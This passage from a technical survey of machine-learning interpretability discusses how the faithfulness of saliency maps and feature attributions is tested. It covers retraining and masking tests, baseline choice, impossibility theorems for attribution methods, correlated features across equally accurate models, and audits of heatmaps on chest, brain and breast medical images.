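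The larger objection is that ROAR tests newly trained networks instead of the one the map explains. Suppose a fracture classifier relies on a hospital's tag and ignores the bone. A faithful map marks the tag, so ROAR removes it from every image. The new network learns to find fractures in the bone, and accuracy may hardly change. If so, the map scores poorly even though it correctly identified the shortcut. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses the test, describes it as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Redundant features cause the same problem because, as Hooker and colleagues note, accuracy might not fall until every copy is removed.

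A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map traces the outline of a bird, removing the top pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap that the new network can use to identify the class. ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, is designed to prevent this leak and avoid the computation needed for retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, then tests the original network. The filled-in image looks less strange than one with black holes, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAD.

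### Masking a patch in a transformer

A transformer can run without some of its patches. A convolutional network expects a full grid of pixels, but attention is a weighted average over however many positions there are. To remove patch j, the experimenter sets every query-key score that points to it to minus infinity before the softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(−∞) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) = 0.

The remaining weights still add up to 1. If the experimenter does this in every layer, no other position receives anything from the patch, so the result is the same as if the patch had never entered the network. The other patches keep their places because each one's representation includes its position.

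The mask has to start in the first layer because, by a later layer, information from the patch has already spread to other positions. Masking the patch then removes only what is left at its own position. Serrano and Smith's experiments had this limitation because they set attention weights to zero after an encoder.

Attention masking avoids adding false content such as black squares, so a drop in the score is easier to interpret. But the score can still change for reasons other than the loss of the masked features. A network trained only on inputs of 196 patches may behave strangely when given 20. Masking also redistributes attention among the remaining tokens, which raised the class score from 0.39 to 3.0 in the earlier two-token example.

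Liu and colleagues removed features in three ways in their test of signs: they used masking, cut tokens out of the input, and replaced words with a placeholder and image regions with zeros. They averaged the results over all three, which makes the result depend less on any one kind of removal but hides any disagreement between them.

Overwriting patches remains common even for transformers. Su and Luo set the 196 patches of each image to zero one by one, starting once with the highest-ranked patch and once with the lowest-ranked. They measure faithfulness as the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On a large set of photographs, this difference was 0.38 for their method, BiCAM, and 0.27 for attention rollout.

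### How the baseline decides the winner

The choice of replacement value can change which ranking is best, even when no strange images are involved. For example, the linear model f = 3·x₁ + x₂ has a score of 2.3 at (0.1, 2). Setting x₂ to zero lowers the score to 0.3, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it only to 2.0, so the best ranking puts x₂ first, as gradient × input does. If each removed feature is instead lowered by 0.1, changing x₁ lowers the score to 2.0 and changing x₂ lowers it only to 2.2, so the best ranking puts x₁ first, as the plain gradient does.

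| Ranking | Deletion score, features set to zero | Deletion score, features lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ first (gradient × input) | 0.15 | 2.05 |
| x₁ first (gradient) | 1.00 | 1.95 |

A linear model applies the same rule to every input, so out-of-distribution inputs don't explain why the winner changes. Setting features to zero measures their contributions relative to zero, while shifting them all by the same amount measures slopes.

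Picard and colleagues prove general versions of both results. For any linear model and a zero baseline, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible deletion score. Occlusion is leave-one-out for image regions, and RISE scores a pixel by the average class score of random partial images that include it. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best if the experimenter adds noise instead of using a zero baseline.

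The second result needs a correction. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each feature by 0.5 on average. In the example, this raises the score to 3.8 if x₁ changes first but only to 2.8 if x₂ changes first, and the gradient ranking comes last. The gradient ranking comes first if the change lowers the features, as in the table. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking still depends on the replacement.

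They then tested more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50 with 11 baselines, including noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that kept only part of its frequency spectrum. The deletion ranking of the methods varied greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could look for one that favoured a particular method.

The insertion ranking was much more stable, but its stability may come from the unusual images used in the test. To measure how unusual an altered image was, Picard and colleagues compared the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were mostly out-of-distribution. Every insertion test starts from a pure baseline image, and the methods that score best are those that make it resemble the training images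 in the fewest steps. The ranking can therefore agree across baselines without showing what mattered in the original photograph. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal, so unusual inputs are less likely to explain its instability.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't solve the problem. Blücher and colleagues proposed this difference in 2024 as a more consistent measure, but Picard and colleagues found it just as unstable when they included baselines that remove more information. Deletion was as unreliable in a vision transformer as in ResNet50, and even insertion became slightly unstable.

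A good baseline would remove information without making the image unusual, but all the standard baselines did better on one of these by doing worse on the other. Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't help if the network relies on the background. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. The test removes the snow first, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the evidence the classifier uses is still in the image.

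They propose building a separate baseline for each network. They search for an image that makes all the values entering the network's last layer zero, while keeping the image's frequencies close to those of real photographs. This baseline removed more information than the standard ones and stayed closer to the training images. But a better trade-off doesn't by itself show that the resulting rankings are right. In the linear model, a researcher with a better baseline would still have to decide whether to measure slopes or contributions.

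### When the tests contradict each other

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a different explanation of the same prediction does best on each of three tests. A classifier has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations, and the last two tests use each explanation's two highest-scoring features.

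| Scores given to features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so the explanation ranks last on sufficiency. It also ranks last on comprehensiveness, because removing those two features still leaves a score of 6, as features 3 and 4 partly replace them. The classifier is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

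According to Shanklin and colleagues, every feature-removal test involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness uses one altered input, with the chosen words removed, and gives a higher score for a larger drop in the predicted probability. Infidelity uses many random changes and averages the squared error between the effect the explanation predicts and the actual effect, so a lower score is better. Faithfulness correlation combines its results with a correlation instead of an average. ROAR doesn't fit this scheme because it retrains the model as well as changing the input.

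They conclude that the intended use has to justify the three choices, because the same list of scores can stand for different claims about the model. A developer who suspects a shortcut needs to know what happens when the highlighted feature is removed, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. Someone who wants a short extract that supports the same prediction needs a measure of sufficiency.

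The intended use may not determine every choice. In the case study of credit refusals, it favoured a particular kind of baseline but did not determine how to divide the effect of interacting features. Developers may also choose a test that makes their method look good and justify it afterwards. Publishing the choices and the reasons for them at least lets others object.

By contrast, *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) expresses ten tests in a common form and proves that one explanation can be optimal on all ten. The theorem assumes that an explanation exists that meets a strong condition: whenever one group of features has a higher total score than another, removing the higher-scoring group has at least as large an effect as removing the other.

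The four-feature classifier shows that this condition can be impossible to meet. The single removals require feature 1 to score above feature 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 4, so features 1 and 2 must have a higher total than features 3 and 4. But removing features 1 and 2 lowers the classifier's score by 14, while removing features 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, which requires the opposite. No set of feature scores meets the condition, so the theorem is vacuously true for this classifier.

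Guo and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They trained a network to produce explanations and compared it with existing methods on 12 tasks. Its explanations had the best or joint best average rank on every task, but those averages ranged from 1.8 to 4.4, where 1 would mean coming first on all ten tests.

### Explanations trained to pass the test

Zhang and Mcmillan searched directly for maps with high insertion scores, which would be the simplest way to get a faithful map if deletion and insertion measured faithfulness. Their program adjusts a mask over the image to maximise the class score from the visible pixels, repeats this at several mask sizes, and averages the masks into a map. On ResNet50, this raised the insertion score to 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method in the comparison. The deletion score, which the program did not optimise, was the worst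 of all the methods.

They then ran the program on completely black images, which contain nothing to explain. It produced a map for 93 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the network. A likely reason is that hiding some of the black pixels creates shapes, because hidden pixels take on a random uniform colour. The program can then search for shapes that the network assigns to the chosen class. It can do the same on a real photograph. If it does, the map shows how a mask can raise the score rather than what raised it in the original image.

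To prevent this, Zhang and Mcmillan limited how far the masked image could change the network's internal values. One version stops the program from switching on units that were inactive for the original photograph. It produced maps for at most 0.4 per cent of black images, and on ResNet50 it scored 0.626 on insertion and 0.093 on deletion. Excluding most of the spurious solutions therefore lowered the insertion score by about a quarter. But similar internal values are only a proxy for the same computation. Hiding an irrelevant background also changes many of these values, so the constraint could exclude some faithful masks too.

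Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, guard against the same problem by training a second network to produce maps that do well on both deletion and insertion. Optimising individual pixels could exploit fine patterns to which a particular classifier is vulnerable, so the training ranks square regions and keeps changing their size and position. On a vision transformer, the maps scored 0.138 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.611 on insertion (higher is better). The strongest competitor, which removes groups of patches from the transformer, scored 0.142 and 0.638. Three further steps of optimisation on each test image improved the new method's scores to 0.122 and 0.649.

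The maps follow the outlines of objects closely, which Schinagl and colleagues count in their favour. However, the second network examines the image through DINOv3, a large vision model trained separately from the classifier, so the sharp outlines may come from what DINOv3 has learned about objects. If so, they are evidence that the maps are plausible, but not of what the classifier used. Schinagl and colleagues describe the deletion and insertion tests as proxies and acknowledge that the scores depend on what replaces the removed parts of the image.

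Møller and colleagues also train a second network, but theirs receives the classifier's internal representations instead of the image. In each training step, it ranks the pixels, keeps a random number of the top-ranked ones, and learns from the resulting class score. Training alternates between replacing the other pixels with zeros, blur and noise. The method, Ra-NEM, had the highest average difference between insertion and deletion scores across four classifiers, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher.

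Møller and colleagues offer further evidence that the maps are good. Changing ResNet50's prediction required removing only 17 per cent of the input in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24 per cent in RISE's order. This result is useful, but the test also replaces the removed input with zeros, so it shares the weaknesses of deletion. The maps also changed almost completely when the classifier's weights were random, but as Møller and colleagues say, this is not surprising, because random weights scramble everything the second network receives.

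On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when zeros replaced the removed features, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur, and it stayed ahead of RISE and integrated gradients each time. This is a much easier test of stability than Picard and colleagues' comparison, because it involves only three methods and three replacements, and all three replacements were used in Ra-NEM's training.

For some classifiers, no single ranking of features can give the best set of every size, even with perfect optimisation. Suppose a classifier scores 0.5 when it receives only feature a, 0.9 when it receives b and c together, and 0 when it receives b or c alone. The best single feature is a, but the best pair is b and c, so a ranking that starts with a can't have the best pair as its top two. Møller and colleagues prove that their objective finds the best set of every size only if each best set contains all the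 smaller ones, and they concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models.

A high score from an optimised map is good evidence that keeping or removing the selected pixels, with the replacement used, strongly affects the classifier tested. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score from a method that had no access to the test, because the optimisation may have exploited a weakness in the test instead of identifying the features behind the prediction. Black images expose one such weakness. Testing the method on classifiers with and without a planted cue would be a harder check.

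## What theorems say no attribution method can do

Even a perfect test of saliency maps would leave some questions unanswered, because a list of scores contains much less information than the classifier it describes. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP can be no better than guessing for some questions about how a class score changes near an input.

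### Two functions with the same scores

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the input's class score and the baseline or average class score. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two functions.

Suppose a lender's classifier uses the number of credit accounts an applicant holds, rescaled linearly to a value x between −1 and 1. In the late-peak version of the classifier, the approval score climbs steadily from 0 at x = −1 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then drops to 0 at x = 1. The early-peak version is its mirror image, with the peak at x = −0.5. A refused applicant at x = 0 asks whether opening a few more accounts would help.

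| | Late peak | Early peak |
|---|---|---|
| Class score at x = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average class score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SHAP value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class score at x = 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

More accounts would help under the late peak and hurt under the early peak, but the attributions are identical. Anyone who sees only the attributions must give the same answer in both cases, so they will be wrong in one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help, because someone who answers "more accounts would help" 70 per cent of the time will be right 70 per cent of the time under the late peak but only 30 per cent of the time under the early one.

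The general proof likewise keeps a function fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere until the attribution reaches a chosen value. For example, if the late-peak function is changed only near the baseline, so that its value there rises from 0 to 2, its integrated gradients score goes from 1 to −1, even though more accounts would still help this applicant. The argument also works when the model has other features, because linearity allows their effects to be added without changing this feature's score.

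The construction works only if the model class is flexible enough to contain both functions and the baseline or population extends beyond the neighbourhood. Neural networks meet the first condition because two ReLUs are enough for either peak. Linear models don't meet it because their slope is the same everywhere, so dividing a feature's contribution by its distance from the baseline gives that slope, and with it the effect of any change in the feature.

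The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The gradient is 1 for the late peak and −1 for the early one, which gives the applicant the right answer for small changes but not for larger ones. At x = 0.8, the late-peak score has fallen to 0.6, although the slope at the applicant's position is positive.

This worst-case result shows that a developer can't rule out such a pair by looking at the attributions, but it doesn't show that trained networks often behave this way. It applies directly to two common uses of attributions, finding spurious features and telling people what they could change to get a different decision.

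For both purposes, running the classifier on altered inputs is more direct. The lender can enter x = 0.2 and read the new score. To find out whether any increase up to 0.2 would help, the lender can try 20 values spaced 0.01 apart. If the slope never exceeds 3 in size, as in this example, the score between two neighboring values can't rise more than 0.015 above both of their scores. Without a limit on the slope, a narrow spike could always lie between two tested values.

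The number of queries needed rises when several features can change together, since ten features with ten possible values each have 10 billion combinations. This approach also requires a more precise question than "Which features matter?", which a set of queries can't answer.

### Correlated features and equally accurate models

A different theorem concerns what happens when a developer trains the same kind of classifier twice. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ask for a ranking of features that is faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking places a feature higher if it has a higher importance score in the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model the training might produce. Complete here means only that the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

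Suppose a tumour's perimeter x₁ and area x₂ always have the same value after rescaling. One training run produces the classifier

f = 0.8·x₁ + 0.2·x₂,

and another produces

g = 0.2·x₁ + 0.8·x₂.

The classifiers f and g make identical predictions on every real tumour, but f relies more on perimeter and g relies more on area. A complete ranking must put one of these measurements above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both classifiers. Either order is therefore unfaithful to one of them. The proof requires only that, for some pair of features, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second.

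Correlation between features makes it likely that equally accurate models will rely on different ones. If swapping two features leaves the pattern in the data unchanged, and the training procedure has no built-in preference for either, then any model that favours one has an equally accurate counterpart that favours the other. Researchers call a set of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) traces the idea to Leo Breiman, who pointed out that importance scores can vary between models in such a set.

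Caraker and colleagues measured how often this happens on a standard breast-cancer dataset with 30 features. They trained 50 gradient-boosted models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Perimeter and area, both measured on the largest cell nuclei in each sample, had a correlation of 0.98. Their order differed in 48 per cent of model pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. High correlation alone didn't make the order unstable. Two other measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but very different importance, and their order changed only 2 per cent of the time.

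A pair of features counted as unstable if its order changed in more than 10 per cent of comparisons, and 37 per cent of all pairs were unstable. Part of this instability arose because each model also had a different split of the data into training and test sets. With the data held fixed, 23 per cent of pairs were unstable. For small neural networks, the figure was 87 per cent. SHAP values for neural networks are estimated from random samples, and this sampling could also change the order, but recomputing the values 20 times for a single network made only 11 per cent of pairs unstable. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks or between the data splits.

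Other kinds of classifier show the same problem. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares attributions only between models that predict the same class for the same input, and still finds that networks with different random starting parameters often have markedly different top-ranked features. In *Signal or noise?*, the maps of heart-recording classifiers from different random starts had a mean correlation of only 0.57 even for recognising a normal rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter. The study says this conflicts with the axiom that equivalent models should get the same attributions. But that axiom applies to models that compute the same function on every possible input, and two accurate networks may not. For example, f and g give different answers on tumours whose area doesn't match their perimeter.

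Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, is to train many models and average each feature's importance over them. In the example, perimeter and area both get 0.5, and the ranking reports a tie. Averaging gives up completeness in exchange for stability. Random differences between the averages shrink as the number of models grows. To get a pair in the right order 95 per cent of the time, the number of models M must be at least

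M = 2.71·σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference in average importance between the two features, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. When the two features are nearly tied, M becomes very large. For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, Δ/σ was about 0.15, so the formula requires 120 models.

Averages of 25 models still put that pair in different orders in 30 per cent of comparisons. Averages of 50 never did, but probably only because there were just 50 models, so every average of 50 would have used the same ones.

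Averaging also produces scores that may not describe any single model. If a clerk enters a tumour's area one unit too high, the output of f rises by 0.2 and the output of g by 0.8, so the averaged importance of 0.5 is wrong for both. Caraker and colleagues recommend the averaged ranking for regulatory reports, and give the example of a refusal letter that would name income or debt depending on the random seed. But an American lender has to report the factors its own model actually used, so if two models relied on different factors, two different letters may both be accurate.

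A single ranking can't describe two models that rely on different features. The theorem therefore matters less to someone debugging one model, who only needs a ranking for that model. Researchers who use a ranking to learn about the disease or the borrowers need it to stay the same across models, so one model's ranking of correlated features is poor evidence for them. They can report the combined importance of the correlated features and say that the order among them is arbitrary.

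### What the usual axioms force a method to be

Researchers often defend an attribution method by listing the axioms it satisfies. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) work out how much freedom three popular axioms leave in choosing a method. The axioms are completeness relative to a baseline, linearity, and sensitivity, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output.

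If a model uses only one feature, the axioms leave no choice. Sensitivity gives every other feature zero, so completeness gives the remaining one the entire difference from the baseline. By linearity, a model that adds up separate functions of single features has only one permitted explanation too. A smooth model f with interactions can be split into a linear approximation around some point x₀ and a remainder R. The axioms fix the scores of the linear part, which gives

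φᵢ(x, f) = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x₀)·(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) + φᵢ(x, R),

where x̄ is the baseline. The first term is gradient × input, measured from the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the remainder's scores are small if f has little curvature and the method responds only slightly to small changes in the model. Any method that satisfies the axioms then gives nearly the same scores as gradient × input, and may inherit its faults.

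The formula is much less informative for a strongly curved model. In the lender's example, the slope times the distance from the baseline is 1 for the late peak and −1 for the early peak, but completeness requires a score of 1 for both, so the remainder for the early peak is 2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their corners. But the curvature at a corner grows without limit as the smoothing becomes finer, so the bound on the remainder becomes useless.

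Methods that satisfy the axioms can also disagree when features interact. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all three axioms, but in the earlier example they divided the value of min(x₁, x₂) differently between x₁ and x₂. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

Sometimes the axioms conflict with what a user means by importance. In the earlier classifier x₁ − x₂, for example, x₂ has no association with the label and only removes interference from x₁. Because this model is linear, under the three axioms x₂ must have a nonzero score wherever it differs from its baseline. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods that give importance to such suppressors, including integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, and treats this as a defect, but a method could avoid it only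 by breaking one of the axioms.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to keep linearity, drop the other two axioms, and start from building blocks simple enough to explain by inspection, which are functions that equal 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. Suppose both features run from 0 to 1, and the rectangle covers a < x₁ ≤ b and c < x₂ ≤ d. Then x₁ gets a score of d − c, the rectangle's length along x₂, if it lies between a and b, and zero otherwise. They reason that if the rectangle covers nearly the whole range of x₂, the output depends almost entirely on x₁.

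Any continuous model is approximately a sum of many small rectangles of different heights. Adding up their scores and making the rectangles ever smaller gives

φ₁(x, f) = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy,

the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies over its range. This is a known quantity, partial dependence. Other scores for the rectangles lead to other existing methods.

Without the axioms, the scores may not add up to the model's output. For f = x₁·x₂ at the input (0.9, 0.1), they are 0.45 and 0.05, although the output is 0.09. The function f = x₁ ignores x₂, but x₂ still gets a score of 0.5. Subtracting the model's average output from every score would fix the second problem but not the first. The approach also can't distinguish the lender's two peaks, because both functions have the same value at the applicant's position. It makes the assumptions behind a score explicit, but the choice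 of score for a rectangle is as open to dispute as an axiom.

### Models with exact contributions

Instead of looking for a better way to explain an arbitrary network, a developer can restrict the network so that its contributions are exact. The simplest restriction is an additive model,

f(x) = a + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … ,

where each g can be a neural network that receives only one feature. The contribution of feature i relative to a baseline is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x̄ᵢ), and removing any group of features changes the output by exactly the sum of their contributions. A developer can also plot each function. The plot would show the lender at once whether the peak comes before or after the applicant, which no single score can.

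Additive models, however, can't represent interactions. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, the best additive approximation to x₁·x₂ is zero everywhere. They also have the same problem with correlated features, since f and g in the tumour example are both additive.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose a looser restriction. Their pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, compute

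y = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x)·zᵢ,

where the zᵢ are features a person can understand, often the input itself. A deep network first examines the whole input and produces a coefficient πᵢ for each feature. The last step multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the products. For any one input the output is therefore an exact sum of visible terms, but the coefficients can change from input to input, so the model can represent interactions.

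Attributions that sum exactly to the output still don't determine which features the network relied on. A PiNet can compute x₁·x₂ by giving x₁ the coefficient x₂ and x₂ the coefficient 0, which attributes the whole output to x₁. It can also give x₁ the coefficient 0 and x₂ the coefficient x₁, which attributes the whole output to x₂. Both correctly describe the final step. But in the first version, changing x₂ still changes the output, because x₂ is the coefficient of x₁.

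Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect whether an image of simple shapes contained a triangle. One version had a poorly chosen decoder, the part of the network that turns its internal representation into coefficients. This version classified the images accurately, but its maps looked random. It had apparently computed the answer first and then spread it over the pixels in no meaningful pattern.

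When the decoder preserved the image's layout, the maps marked the triangles, even though the training labels indicated only whether a triangle was present. Lobet and Chiaromonte compared these maps with Grad-CAM maps of ordinary convolutional networks, training 30 networks of each kind. The raw PiNet maps matched the triangles better, but when they converted each map to black and white at the best possible threshold, the standard PiNets did slightly worse than Grad-CAM. Extra training techniques made up the difference, and showing the networks 25 correct maps made the results nearly perfect. But choosing the best threshold required the correct maps for the test images, which a developer normally wouldn't have.

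A harder task was to map floods from satellite images. The PiNet was trained only on the total area of water in each image, which it predicted by summing its values for the individual pixels. Its overlap with hand-drawn flood maps was 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.332 for a similar network trained directly on those maps. The PiNet's error in the total area of water was less than half the other network's, as one would expect from its training.

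Both experiments compare the maps with where a person would expect the evidence to be. Because each coefficient can depend on the whole image, a PiNet could mark a triangle correctly while relying on something in the background to find it. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a network that highlights a cat only when a litter box is beside it. They propose a training penalty to discourage this, but leave a thorough test to later work. One such test would be to plant a cue in the background and check whether it changes the coefficients.

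PiNets offer a better way to average over models because the average of several PiNets is itself a PiNet. When their outputs are simple sums, its coefficients are the averages of the original coefficients. If a developer deploys the average, its scores describe the model that makes the decisions, whereas DASH's averaged scores describe a collection of models, of which only one may be in use. In the triangle experiment, Lobet and Chiaromonte also multiplied each image by its own map and classified the result. Averages of ten PiNets lost the least accuracy, and their results varied least between training runs.

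## Medical image classifiers

Radiologists can outline a tumour or a collapsed lung by hand, and researchers often use these outlines to test localisation, which is whether a heatmap highlights the diseased area. This test doesn't show whether the highlighted region drives the classifier's output. The earlier tumour classifier, for example, relied on a scanner's mark, so a faithful heatmap would highlight the mark and fail the test.

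### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest radiographs in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained convolutional networks to recognise pneumonia and pneumothorax (air leaking into the space around a lung), using labels that recorded only whether the disease was present. They then used each pixel's saliency score to predict whether the pixel lay inside the outline or box that radiologists had drawn around the disease, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A map that ranks every diseased pixel above every healthy one scores 1, and a random map scores roughly the share of the image that the disease occupies.

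The saliency maps were compared with two baselines. One was a network trained on the outlines or boxes, and the other was the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient.

| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
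| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, a version of integrated gradients that scores whole regions instead of single pixels, located the disease significantly better than an average picture that was the same for every patient. The other seven methods did no better than the average picture.

XRAI located disease best but failed a randomisation test on both diseases. The test compared a method's maps before and after all the network's weights were reset. A method passed if these maps were less similar than the maps of two different radiographs are to each other. XRAI's maps did not change that much, so they depended too little on what the network had learned. This may be because XRAI builds its maps from regions of the image, whose boundaries may look alike whichever network it explains.

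Five of the eight methods failed this test for pneumothorax and two failed it for pneumonia. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests on photographs, passed for both conditions. These results are less reliable than the localisation results because the comparison used SSIM, which can favour noisy maps. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps of a network with random weights matched the radiologists' boxes better than maps of the trained network did, and this finding doesn't depend on SSIM.

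Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate disease in an image train a network for that task. That advice is sound, but following it doesn't reveal what the original classifier relied on.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps with radiologists at locating findings on chest radiographs. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten kinds of finding, and three others drew a second set. The team tested seven saliency methods on three kinds of convolutional network and turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold. Grad-CAM, with heatmaps averaged over 30 networks, did best overall, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24.0 per cent worse than the second group of radiologists achieved. On a more lenient measure, whether the brightest point fell inside the reference outline, it was 29.4 per cent worse.

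The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent. Grad-CAM did worse on small or irregularly shaped findings, probably because it enlarges a coarse grid and can't trace fine edges. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), it overlapped with the reference more than the second group of radiologists did, possibly because radiologists disagree about where these hazy areas end.

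The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show that a localisation score can reveal little about faithfulness. The classifier detected these devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only 35.5 per cent of cases. Either the map was too coarse to mark a thin tube or the classifier was using something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the classifier or the saliency method is responsible for poor localisation.

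Arun and colleagues describe a case in which the classifier would cause a mismatch between the saliency map and the area outlined as a pneumothorax. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest tube, so a network may rely on the tube, much of which can lie outside the outlined area.

Localisation also gives little indication of whether a prediction is correct. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined 1,528 integrated gradients maps of three classifiers, with particular attention to the classifiers' mistakes. They used radiographs from the public VinDr-CXR dataset and kept the bounding boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. Even for correct predictions, no classifier's maps had more than 15.3 per cent of their total score inside the boxes.

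When a classifier predicted the wrong disease, its heatmaps still concentrated on an abnormal area more than expected by chance. For 51.4 per cent of the findings that one classifier missed, including every enlarged heart, the heatmap marked the abnormality. A hospital reviewer who checks whether the heatmap covers the disease could therefore approve a wrong diagnosis. These heatmaps may nonetheless show what the classifier relied on, since it may have used the right area but classified it incorrectly.

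The audit explained only the top predicted class, so it left out pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. One of the three classifiers also narrowly failed the randomisation check, with a correlation of 0.512, compared with 0.263 and −0.164 for the other two.

### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Some developers respond to poor localisation by changing how they train the classifier. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested one such method on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish three types of tumour, once normally and once with an extra loss term that makes the network's Grad-CAM maps follow changes to the image. For example, the map of a mirrored slice should match the mirrored map of the original. Neither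 training run used the radiologists' tumour outlines.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of localisation improved, while the three measures of faithfulness changed in different directions or not at all. The changes in insertion and deletion are also small compared with the variation of about 0.07 in each score across the five patient splits. The two columns also describe different networks, because the extra term changed the classifier as well as its maps. A higher insertion score could therefore mean that the new network can reach a confident answer from less of the image.

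With ordinary training, the network classified 94.9 per cent of pituitary tumours correctly, but only 3.2 per cent of the maps' total score fell inside the tumour. Yet the maps had an excellent deletion score of 0.07 for this class. Taken at face value, these results mean that the maps found what the network relied on, and that most of it was outside the tumour.

That reading is possible, because earlier research showed that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other information, such as which slice someone chose to represent the patient. But the insertion score for pituitary tumours was only 0.43, compared with 0.96 for meningiomas. The network may predict a pituitary tumour only when nearly the whole image is present, in which case removing parts of the image in any order would give a low deletion score. Removing them in a random order would have distinguished the two explanations,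 but Akter and colleagues don't report that test.

### Deletion tests on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, included a random order when they tested maps of a breast MRI classifier. The classifier is a transformer that analyses a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. The dataset contained 1,022 single-breast scans, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained the transformer on most of the scans and tested the maps on 116 others.

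Researchers compared seven saliency methods and removed image patches in four ways: making them black, making them white, setting them to the scan's lowest intensity, and masking them in the attention layers. The table gives deletion scores for some of the patch rankings. Gradient attention rollout multiplies the attention weights by their gradients before combining the layers.

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
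|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
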